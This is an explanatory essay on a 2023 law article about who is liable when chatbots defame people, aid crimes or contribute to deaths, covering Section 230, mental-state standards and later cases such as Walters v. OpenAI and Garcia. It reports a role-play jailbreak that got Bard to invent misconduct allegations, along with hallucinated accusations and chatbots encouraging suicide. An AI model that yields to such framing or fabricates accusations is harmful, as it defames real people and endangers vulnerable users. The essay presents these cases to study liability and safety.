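# Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley on liability for harmful AI speech prompted by users

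## What did the article ask, and which ideas does it rest on?

Under US law, a person who ruins someone's reputation with a falsehood, or talks someone through a crime, may have to pay damages or face prosecution. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now produce the same kinds of text without a human choosing the words. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) ask when anyone is legally liable for that text. The article appears in the Journal of Free Speech Law, a peer-reviewed journal, volume 3, pages 589–650. Stanford Law School's web page for the article gives the wrong page range, 489–588. Page 489 is the start of law professor Eugene Volokh's article on libel by language models.

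Peter Henderson and Tatsunori Hashimoto are computer scientists, and Henderson was finishing a law degree at the time. Mark Lemley is a professor at Stanford Law School. The article draws on both fields. Before the legal analysis, about eighteen of its sixty-two pages explain how engineers build language models and try to make them safer.

Developers put much effort into red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Henderson and colleagues asked whether the outputs that testers look for pose a real legal risk to the companies that make and run the models. The answer matters because legal risk gives a company a financial reason to invest in safety, and without that risk the law adds little to the motives of conscience and reputation.

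### How a model comes to accuse an innocent person

A foundation model is a large model trained on a wide range of text to predict what comes next, and then adapted to many uses. The text includes web pages, court opinions and books, and there is too much of it for anyone to vet by hand. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the basic design, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete, without looking up any facts.

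When a user asks what a certain person was accused of, the most likely next text is an account of an accusation, so a model trained only to predict text will tend to supply one. For a famous case, such as Henderson and colleagues' example of Richard Nixon and the burglary cover-up, the account may well be right because the training text repeats it so often. For someone who appears less often, the model relies on loose statistical associations. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely claimed that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and Henderson and colleagues suspect that this was the only connection. Even then, the newer GPT-4 version did not produce the claim.

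The result is a hallucination, a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. Clean training data would not eliminate hallucinations, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compared generating text with the easier task of sorting statements, half of them true and half random errors, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. The proof shows that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, minus some correction terms that are small for the facts at issue here. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that never saw them in training can only guess when sorting. It will then make errors when generating text too, even if every sentence it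 trained on was true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model that has completed only this first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Whether a given professor ever lost a trade-secrets case seems to be a similar kind of fact.

Later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure.

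False accusations also look like true ones. Henderson and colleagues observed that models make them resemble real reporting, including with made-up quotations from made-up articles in reputable newspapers. More recent measurements also suggest that models' errors are hard to spot. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each in a clear form and in a form with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when wrong than when right (24.7% against 11.1%), but the difference was too small for a reader to sort good answers from bad. None of the five was a frontier model, and the researchers had instructed all of them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

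Accusations of this kind continued after 2023. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a Norwegian user who asked ChatGPT about himself and got a false story that he had murdered his children. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a 2025 suit against Meta in which the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that the company's Llama model falsely placed him in the January 6 Capitol riot.

### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and fine-tuning

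Red teams test for much more than defamation. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of GPT-4 would readily answer questions about how to launder money undetected or kill as many people as possible with one dollar. The teams include both experts and people with no technical background, and developers use their findings to build safeguards, according to Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson's plain-language summary of the work.

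A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past those safeguards. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer when the authors asked what Peter Henderson was accused of. When they put "Be a great private investigator" in front of the same question, Bard produced detailed allegations of academic misconduct, including made-up quotations from Henderson. A plain question can also produce a false accusation. Whether the user wrote a jailbreak or asked a plain question matters later, when the issue is how much of the blame belongs to the user.

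Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour. Typically, contractors write good answers to sample instructions, from a few thousand to a few million, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. In human feedback training, people may also rate the model's answers, and the developer uses the ratings to steer it. Both methods can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but training a model to follow instructions better also makes it follow harmful ones better. Henderson and colleagues point out that one widely used body of training text includes material from a website that gives instructions and encouragement for self-harm. Such material might be hard to extract from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, but a model tuned to be as responsive as possible might provide it. Outsiders can also fine-tune models. One researcher trained a model on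 hate speech from the message board 4chan and set it to post there automatically.

### Two steps, and a constitutional limit

In the article, "liability" covers torts and crimes, and the same act can be both. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. A crime is an offence that the state prosecutes and can punish with prison.

Henderson and colleagues divide the analysis into two steps. A court first asks whether the defendant is immune under Section 230, the US statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Where the statute applies, the claim generally fails at once. Otherwise, the court turns to liability and asks whether the plaintiff or prosecutor can prove every element of the particular wrong. The system's design affects both answers, so the article discusses engineering at length.

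The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech against the government, narrows the second step. It also bears on lawsuits between private parties, for reasons that Tone (2026) traces in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an explainer for the free-speech advocacy group FIRE. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court reasoned that a state exercises its power when its courts enforce its tort law against speech, and that fear of ruinous damages would silence true statements along with false ones. The protection can be hard on victims. Two people who trusted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate a species that the book described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court held that the publisher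 owed its readers no duty to check the book's accuracy.

Tone would extend the same protection to most of what chatbots produce. This assumes that a model's output counts as protected speech, which scholars dispute. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued in a companion essay that it probably does, partly because users have a right to receive information no matter who or what generates it. Peter Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues the opposite and warns that, if such scholars are right, the consequences for lawmaking will be dire, as legislators are now proposing AI safety rules. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* leaves that debate to the companion essay and assumes that free-speech limits will usually apply.

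### The ladder of mental states

Those limits depend largely on state of mind (*mens rea*), meaning what a defendant must have known, intended or disregarded to be liable or guilty. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four levels of *mens rea*. The table shortens each definition and applies it to an imaginary company whose chatbot falsely calls a man a robber.

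| State of mind | Shortened definition | The company, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | never tested for false accusations, though a careful developer would have |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards such a risk | saw the model accuse this man falsely in tests, and released it unchanged |
| Knowledge | Is aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result | has proof that the claim is false, and knows the chatbot still repeats it |
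| Purpose | Has the result as a conscious aim | tuned the model to smear him |

Proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies any lower one. Civil courts use the same words a little differently. Under the *Model Penal Code*, negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, but in an ordinary tort case, failing to take reasonable care is enough. Some claims, notably certain suits over defective products, require no fault at all.

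In defamation law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. It does not require spite, despite the name. Public figures must prove it, while private individuals can generally win compensation by showing negligence. Both standards presuppose a defendant with a mind, which a program lacks. A court must therefore look to the people who built the program, ran it or typed the prompt, and they may never have seen the harmful sentence.

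### From test prompts to legal claims

Henderson and colleagues connect the engineers' worries with the lawyers' in a table that pairs red-team scenarios with bodies of law and existing cases. A model that generates a false and damaging claim about someone raises the question of defamation, already at issue in two lawsuits from 2023, *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Battle v. Microsoft*. A model that persuades an immigrant to overstay a visa by giving false information about the process might fall under federal laws against human smuggling, as in *United States v. Hansen*, which involved a man who sold a bogus route to citizenship. Detailed instructions for hurting people or building weapons could lead to claims for wrongful death or for aiding and abetting murder, like those against the publisher of a manual for contract killers in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. A false assurance that a product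 or activity is safe might count as negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim raised in the mushroom case.

The table lists possible claims but does not predict who would win them, and the authors warn that not every scenario in it leads to liability. Apart from the two defamation suits, every precedent it lists concerns human speakers, conventional publishers or social media platforms, so these precedents apply to language models only by analogy. Some content that red-teamers commonly test for, such as hate speech, may be offensive but not unlawful.

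The authors analyze three legal regimes in detail. Defamation is a false statement, made to a third party with the required state of mind, that harms someone's reputation. Speech integral to criminal conduct helps bring about another unlawful act, and the First Amendment does not protect it. Wrongful death, which the authors treat together with personal injury, concerns words that lead to someone being hurt or killed.

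Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley largely left out product liability, meaning liability for injury caused by a defective product. They omitted it from their table and remarked in a footnote that courts had not applied it to pure speech, though summaries of the article sometimes list product defects as one of its main theories. Nina Brown argued more fully for that approach in a separate article in the same journal's 2023 symposium on AI. As Margot Kaminski explains it in *Risky Speech Systems* (2024), Brown would treat a chatbot as defective if its design made defamatory statements likely. The omission is more noticeable now than it was in 2023 because, according to Tone, many of the most prominent injury suits against AI developers include product claims.

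The authors also exclude the actions of autonomous agents. A model that decided to write and spread malware to finish a task could break computer-crime law, but they class that as conduct and confine themselves to speech. Henderson's summary for Stanford HAI states the assumption that models "do not take autonomous actions in the world". That was a fair simplification for the chatbots of 2023, but it now leaves out a good deal. The same model may hold a conversation and act on a user's behalf, and a court would have to work out which of the two a claim is about. The authors mention privacy, discrimination and consumer protection only briefly.

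Henderson and colleagues argue that the makers of generative AI should not have blanket immunity for what their models produce, whether because a statute grants it or because plaintiffs can never prove their claims. They are just as wary of blanket liability, and want legal rules that take account of how each system works and reward design choices that make it more truthful and safe.

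## Does Section 230 protect a company from claims over what its model writes?

Section 230 probably does not protect a company when its model composes the text itself. A company that only passes on other people's words has a much stronger claim to protection, and many AI products do some of both. Henderson and colleagues therefore examined the main designs separately rather than giving a single answer for generative AI.

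### The statutory test

Section 230(c)(1) covers only information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. As Reason explains the rule, if someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, that person is responsible and Meta is not. Because the information must come from "another" provider, an AI company has no protection for content that it helped to create, even if someone else helped too.

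Nearly every website at least arranges its users' words, so courts need a way to tell editing from authorship. They ask whether the service made a "material contribution", meaning that it supplied whatever makes the content unlawful. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, protected a review site that relied on its users' text. The same court had ruled against a housing website in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). That site required users to answer questions it had written, which were legally suspect because they invited discrimination.

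Some claims fall outside Section 230. The statute does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it would not stop a federal prosecution over a model's help with a crime. It also does not bar some claims about product design, such as a Georgia suit over a Snapchat filter that allegedly encouraged speeding. Henderson and colleagues question whether it protects models that run offline on a user's own device, since it covers services that connect many users to a server. They add that a developer could easily meet this requirement, for example by having the model check the time online.

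### From composing to quoting

A baseline model, trained to predict text but not yet refined, writes new sentences. Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 immunity is unlikely in many such cases, because nobody else provided those sentences. They allow for exceptions when a model reproduces its training text word for word or imitates material a user pasted in, because the more an output copies, the more the model resembles a search engine or a message board.

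An extractive system answers only by quoting existing sources, as Google's "featured snippets" do. This design has the best chance of immunity because courts have already protected search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit shielded Google from a suit over the excerpt its software placed under a search result. All of the excerpt's words came from the linked page, although one could call the excerpt itself new content.

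In retrieval-augmented generation, the model fetches documents and writes its own answer from them. A faithful paraphrase is close to a search snippet, but the model can also add claims that no fetched page contains. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of generative search engines by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which the cited sources fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. Today's systems may do better, but any unsupported sentence still raises the same legal problem. A citation may even worsen it by making an invented claim look credible. A court would have to work out how much of an answer came from the sources rather than the model.

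Immunity is even more doubtful if a company trains its model on human feedback that the company itself supplies. A developer that pays contractors to write sample answers looks like a company creating speech for its own website, which Section 230 does not usually protect. Ratings that users volunteer may count as third-party content, but relying on users alone is risky. In 2016, users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing a lot of harmful speech.

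The company that trains a model may not be the one that offers it to the public. Henderson and colleagues give the example of HuggingFace Chat, which hosted only models made by others. They think such a host probably has immunity, while the model's creator may not. They make this point only in a footnote. A plaintiff could respond that the harmful sentence did not exist until the host ran the model.

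### One wrong answer, five systems

Henderson and colleagues describe a Google search for what to do when someone has a seizure. Google presented as advice a medical website's list of what *not* to do. It has since corrected the result. Suppose a reader had followed the advice and hurt someone. The article discusses only the extractive version of this case. The other rows of the table apply its reasoning to other versions of the same mistake.

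| System | How the bad advice arises | Immunity under Section 230(c)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | The model composes it from patterns in its training text | Unlikely |
| Extractive system | The software quotes the list without the "do not" heading | Uncertain, because the words are the website's but the cut reversed their meaning |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The model fetches the page and rewrites the list as instructions | Unlikely for the rewritten advice, likely for anything quoted faithfully |
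| Model trained on human feedback | The model follows the pattern of sample answers from paid contractors | Doubtful, especially if the contractors made the same mistake |
| Website hosting another company's model | Any of the above | Likely for the host, but perhaps not for the model's creator |

The extractive system is the hardest case. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to be less willing to grant immunity here, because the company's alteration makes the text dangerous. That follows from *Kimzey*, but Google could cite *O'Kroley* in response. In that case, Google's excerpt ran together two unrelated entries from a list of court cases, so that Colin O'Kroley seemed to be involved in one about indecency with a child. Google won even though its software had created the false impression by cutting the text.

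### A penalty for making models safer

A company may keep its Section 230 immunity when its system copies a stranger's encouragement of suicide word for word. If the company instead trains its model to avoid such material and write something better, the answers become the company's own, and it may be liable whenever the training fails, as every known method sometimes does.

Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove an incentive of this kind. Courts had held that online services that removed some offensive posts were liable for the ones they missed, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Henderson and colleagues fear that the law now creates a similar incentive again. Section 230 also gives no protection against copyright claims, so a system that relies more on particular passages by other people has a better case for immunity from other claims but a worse case for fair use.

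Fine-tuning a chatbot probably reduces its developer's immunity less than the suicide example suggests. A baseline model already composes its own text, so its developer has little immunity to lose. The larger loss comes from moving from quoting to composing, which AI companies have done anyway. A system limited to quotations could not draft a letter or write a new program.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley rely for their remedy on Section 230(c)(2), a less familiar part of the statute. It protects a service from civil liability when the service removes or restricts, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", no matter who created the material. They would read this provision broadly, so that a company that would not otherwise be liable for its system's design does not become liable because it tried to remove false speech.

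Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh argued in 2021 for a narrower reading. They reasoned that the other categories on the list were all kinds of speech that telecommunications law traditionally regulated, so "otherwise objectionable" should cover only speech that the law could regulate on electronic media. Henderson and colleagues answer that the text contains no such limit. They add that false accusations would qualify even on the narrower reading, because the law could regulate defamation in telecommunications just as it did elsewhere.

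Even if Henderson and colleagues are right about those two words, the clause would give a company only limited protection, because it covers removing material and an injured person will usually sue over what the model wrote. A broad reading could stop a court from counting a safety filter against the company, but it would not excuse a false accusation that the filter missed. Henderson and colleagues concede that the clause might not cover a model trained on messages that the company wrote by hand. They see a better argument for covering a system that mostly quotes other sources, adds some text of its own and leaves out objectionable material.

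### The argument for immunity

Jess Miers argued in a 2023 post on the technology site Techdirt that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. According to Henderson and colleagues, this position holds that the outputs derive mostly from other people's content, and that even a small amount of verbatim copying may justify some protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring made a more limited case in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), which compares a neutral platform to a pipe that carries other people's water. The closer a generative tool stays to organizing users' content, the stronger its defence, so the firm advises clients to keep records showing that outputs derive from what users wrote.

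The argument is weakest when the model invents something. ChatGPT may have drawn the subject of its false trade-secrets claim from Lemley's articles, but the accusation was not in them. That accusation makes the sentence defamatory, so under the *Kimzey* test the material contribution came from the model. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* likewise rejects the defence that chatbots merely "remix" their training data, at least where a plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That may be hard to prove against a company that keeps its training data private. Miers's position is stronger when a model repeats an accusation that someone published.

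A ruling about a data broker also counts against the remix defence. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a case in which the court treated LiveRamp as the content provider of dossiers it had compiled on people. Assembling a new document was enough to make LiveRamp responsible for it "in whole or in part".

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not protect AI chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 Supreme Court argument, though his remark, like Cox's view, does not bind courts. Gorsuch said that AI can write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content.

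### What courts have decided since the article

Henderson and colleagues illustrated the statute's reach with a Pennsylvania suit against TikTok over the "Blackout Challenge", a trend in which children choked themselves. A trial court had dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2024 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The appeals court held that the statute did not cover TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which had used a child's personal data and online activity to select a video of the challenge for her.

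TikTok had not made the video. If a company can lose its protection by choosing other people's content for a particular user, even an extractive system is at risk, since it too chooses what each user sees. Its maker could reply that the system answers a user's question, whereas TikTok offered the video unprompted. Two other appeals courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, protected automated recommendations in 2019, so the outcome may depend on where the plaintiff sues.

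*Bouck v. Meta*, a March 2026 decision by a federal trial judge in California, comes closer to the question of generated text. Investors lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks, which scammers advertised on Facebook and Instagram. According to the complaint, the scammers used a Meta tool that generates additional wording and images to go with an advertiser's message. Meta argued that the tool was neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The scammers had inspired the wording, he wrote, but "that language is still the creation of Meta". Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, summarizes the ruling as allowing a service to structure its users' information but not to create the information itself.

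On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped write them. The two rulings distinguish new text from other people's text, much as Henderson and colleagues did. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) writes that *Bouck* could mean Section 230 covers text that a model copies verbatim but little else that it produces.

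*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. One trial judge was deciding whether the complaint could go forward, before anyone had proved what the tool wrote, and the case concerned an advertising tool rather than a chatbot. The investors also lost in the end. They had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements. In June 2026 Seeborg ruled that if Meta had done so, the suit was really about securities fraud, and federal law barred the investors from bringing it under state law.

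In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, which makes it less useful to every company that relies on it. Meta faces thousands of suits alleging that its platforms encourage addictive behaviour. When a trial judge let many of the claims proceed, Meta appealed immediately, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to stand trial. The court rejected that argument in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about the statute in 2016.

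A judge can still dismiss a claim under Section 230 at the outset. But a company that loses at that stage must normally wait for a final judgment to appeal. In the meantime it may have to hand over internal documents, which for an AI developer could include test results. Cope (2026), writing for the EFF, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the judges did not discuss *Roommates.com*, in which a larger panel of the same court wanted to spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles". The opinion cites *Roommates.com* several times but never addresses that passage.

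### Why AI companies seldom test the defence

Meta invoked Section 230 for its advertising tool, but chatbot makers have been more reluctant to do so. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had raised several defences in a suit against it but not Section 230. The interviewee took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work.

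AI companies may also have tactical reasons not to raise Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that a company has little reason to risk a damaging precedent on Section 230 or the First Amendment when it can win on narrower grounds, for instance that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. A company that claims First Amendment protection for an output as its own speech will also struggle to argue that someone else provided it, as Section 230 requires. Crowell & Moring warned in late August 2026 that tools that generate original text might end up with neither protection. Some plaintiffs avoid the issue too, by describing the chatbot as a defective product so that their case does not depend on speech.

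Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute. Henderson and colleagues note that the bill can support either side, since a proposal to exclude AI implies that current law might cover it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still described whether Section 230 protects generative output as a new question for the courts.

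Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley would not exclude AI from Section 230 altogether, though. Without any immunity, every dispute would require a detailed inquiry into liability, and developers could never eliminate the risk because no safeguard is perfect. If courts then read liability broadly, companies might be unable to release models at all.

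## What must be proved in defamation, crime and death cases?

When Section 230 does not protect a company, a court must still decide whether the company is liable. In defamation, crime and death cases, the main difficulty is proving state of mind, because everyone at the company may be unaware of the harmful sentence.

### Defamation

A falsehood defames someone only if it reaches at least one third party, which lawyers call publication. If Lemley asks a chatbot about himself and reads a false accusation, he has no claim. If a stranger asks the same question, the company has probably published the accusation to that stranger, and a stranger who forwards it publishes it again. The words must also come across as fact, and someone who asks for a story about a robber with a real person's name knows that the answer is fiction.

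A private person suing for defamation can usually win compensation by proving negligence. If the statement involves a matter of public concern, however, they must prove actual malice, the standard for public figures, to win punitive damages or damages without proof of loss.

Every AI company knows that its models sometimes produce falsehoods, but it may not know that a model calls a particular man a robber. For actual malice, courts have generally required knowledge about the particular claim or willful blindness, which means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. In a 2023 California case, a politician kept accusing an opponent of a dishonourable discharge after the opponent had produced an official document showing otherwise. The politician never checked the document, and the court held that this could support a finding of actual malice. Similarly,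 in copyright law, a video site is not liable merely because it knows that some uploads infringe. Henderson and colleagues therefore think a public figure is unlikely to win unless the company knew about the specific falsehood. They think the question is unsettled for negligence, where a court might ask only whether the company should have known that its chatbot could defame people in general.

Notice from the victim can give a company the knowledge it lacked. Eugene Volokh argues, in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, that a company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if someone alerts it to a recurring false statement and it fails to take prompt and reasonable steps. Robby Starbuck's second lawsuit, this time against Google, may test how much a company must know. In the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative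 Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products spread falsehoods about him for nearly two years, including that he was a child rapist. He also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, which would amount to purpose. According to Claims Journal (2026), a Delaware judge's July 2026 ruling identified that allegation among the case's novel issues but left them undecided.

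### Disclaimers and *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 ChatGPT's home page warned new users that its answers might be wrong. Henderson and colleagues doubt that such warnings will often prevent liability. Many users dismiss them as boilerplate, and despite the warnings, lawyers have relied on court cases that ChatGPT made up. OpenAI's own app-store listing advertised "Instant Answers". Warnings may also become less effective as models improve, because users who rarely see errors are less prepared for them. The law professor Orin Kerr, by contrast, thought at the time that anyone who had used ChatGPT a few times should have realized that it gets facts wrong.

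Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley allow an exception when a disclaimer actually leads the user to understand that the output is untrue, because the output then doesn't harm the victim's reputation with that user. A user who repeats the claim despite the warning may take on more of the legal risk.

*Walters v. OpenAI* came close to this exception. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary said the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Riehl knew it sometimes made things up, had seen several warnings, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he knew the claim was false.

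In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog sets out three independent grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts".
- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, so he could not show negligence. As a public figure he also needed actual malice, but OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations.
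- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He had not made the retraction request needed for punitive damages, and without actual malice he could not recover presumed damages either.

The ruling on negligence favours AI companies more than the 2023 article did. Walters argued that it was careless to release a model known to hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took, which is in effect strict liability. Knowing in general that a model makes errors was therefore not enough even for negligence, the lower standard, a question Henderson and colleagues had left open.

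But Riehl's disbelief made the case easy. Cason relied on the disclaimers as well as on what Riehl knew. Goldman's blog notes that such suits would have little point if disclaimers were enough by themselves, and that a company as large as OpenAI essentially sets the industry standard by which a court judges it. The assumption that readers will doubt a chatbot is likely to weaken as people come to trust these systems at work, according to the media-law blog Inforrm. A plaintiff who lost a job because an employer believed the chatbot would have a much stronger case than Walters did.

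Few other suits have produced rulings on these questions. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that a court sent *Battle v. Microsoft* to arbitration and that Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta settled within four months. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026), Volokh counted the eighth and ninth American libel suits over AI output. Both allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents. Newspapers regularly face such claims, and readers have more reason to believe a summary of a real document than of an invented one.

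### Speech that helps a crime

The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct requires a link to some other unlawful act. Henderson and colleagues explain that a legislature therefore cannot invoke it simply by labelling the speech itself a crime. Even when speech loses constitutional protection, a prosecutor or plaintiff must still prove a particular offence or tort, often aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong.

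Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley imagine a user who asks a model for a manual on becoming a hitman, follows it and kills someone. Paladin Enterprises, a book publisher, faced almost the same claim after a reader used *Hit Man*, its detailed guide to contract killing, to kill three people. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a civil suit for aiding and abetting, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment would not protect Paladin if it had published the book for the specific purpose of assisting murder. Purpose is normally very hard to prove, but Paladin had formally conceded for the case that it intended to assist murderers and other criminals. The court expected to see such evidence "in only the rarest case", and AI developers are unlikely to make the same concession.

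In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of victims of an attack by the terrorist group ISIS on an Istanbul nightclub sued several social media companies under a statute that allows claims for aiding terrorism. They argued that the companies knew ISIS had accounts and that their algorithms promoted its content. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies because ISIS had used standard features and the plaintiffs could not connect the algorithms closely enough to that particular attack. In *United States v. Hansen* the same year, the Court upheld a ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only purposeful help with specific acts that the defendant knew to be illegal. Under that reading, a chatbot's bad visa advice would be unlikely to make its developer guilty.

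Henderson and colleagues conclude from these cases that an AI company would face liability only in extreme circumstances. Negligence is not enough, and general knowledge that a model gives dangerous advice probably isn't either. They say a company might be at risk if it told employees to make the model as helpful as possible on every request, with no exception for crime, and an employee knowingly trained it to give better answers to criminals. The employee's knowledge might then count as the company's, but Henderson and colleagues think such a lapse would be rare.

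The comparison with Twitter may understate an AI company's risk of liability. Twitter carried messages that ISIS had written, while a chatbot that answers a would-be killer composes the instructions for that user. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court suggested that a plaintiff might need less proof of what the defendant knew if the defendant's help was more direct, active and substantial. A plaintiff could argue that custom-written instructions are that kind of help. Still, the company would need some awareness of the crime, and it often learns of a conversation only afterwards.

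The Supreme Court applied *Taamneh* again in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico alleged that American gunmakers kept selling to dealers they knew were supplying traffickers. The justices unanimously held that this was not enough for aiding and abetting, partly because Mexico had not identified specific criminal sales that the gunmakers had assisted. An AI company could use the same argument against a claim that it knew some of its users were criminals.

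### Death and injury

In 2023 a Belgian widow said that a chatbot had encouraged her husband's suicide during six weeks of conversation about climate change. To assess cases like this, Henderson and colleagues first ask whether a person would be liable for the same words. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts court upheld an involuntary manslaughter conviction against a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to end his life and urged him on when he hesitated. The court held that reckless conduct could include words. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge or purpose, but Carter knew her boyfriend was considering suicide, while a chatbot company may know only that some of its many users are suicidal. Henderson and colleagues also doubt that other courts will follow *Carter* where the case rests on speech alone, particularly speech from an AI system.

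Many dangerous answers are wrong without anyone intending harm. The injured readers lost in the mushroom-guide case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, and the legal scholar Jane Bambauer explains such decisions partly by the lack of any general duty to give strangers accurate information. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), however, California's Supreme Court allowed a student to sue school officials who had given falsely positive references for an administrator who then got a new job and sexually assaulted her. A chatbot's reply to one user's medical question resembles both cases in some ways. Like the mushroom guide, the model serves a vast audience that its maker never meets, but each answer, like a reference letter, responds to a particular request.

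The plaintiff must also prove causation. Henderson and colleagues say that in suicide cases the legal standards encourage defendants to portray the victim as mentally unstable and blame the death on that instability. A court may be able to see from chat logs exactly what someone read, but it cannot determine from them what the person would have done otherwise.

### *Garcia* and the turn to product liability

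Product liability, which Henderson and colleagues set aside, offers plaintiffs a way to avoid proving the defendant's state of mind. Under strict product liability, they must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, regardless of what the maker knew. The authors knew of courts applying strict liability to only one kind of publication, aeronautical charts.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intense exchanges with its chatbots. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment barred the suit. On May 21, 2025, federal district judge Anne Conway in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case proceed. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, explain that Conway treated the app as a product only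 where the alleged defect lay in its design, not in the ideas or expression it contained. Garcia alleged that the design was defective because the characters imitated human mannerisms and the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content or report problems. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged flaws.

The court also kept Google in the case as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and gave its developer access to essential computing infrastructure. Companies that supply models to other businesses may therefore face product claims over apps they did not release.

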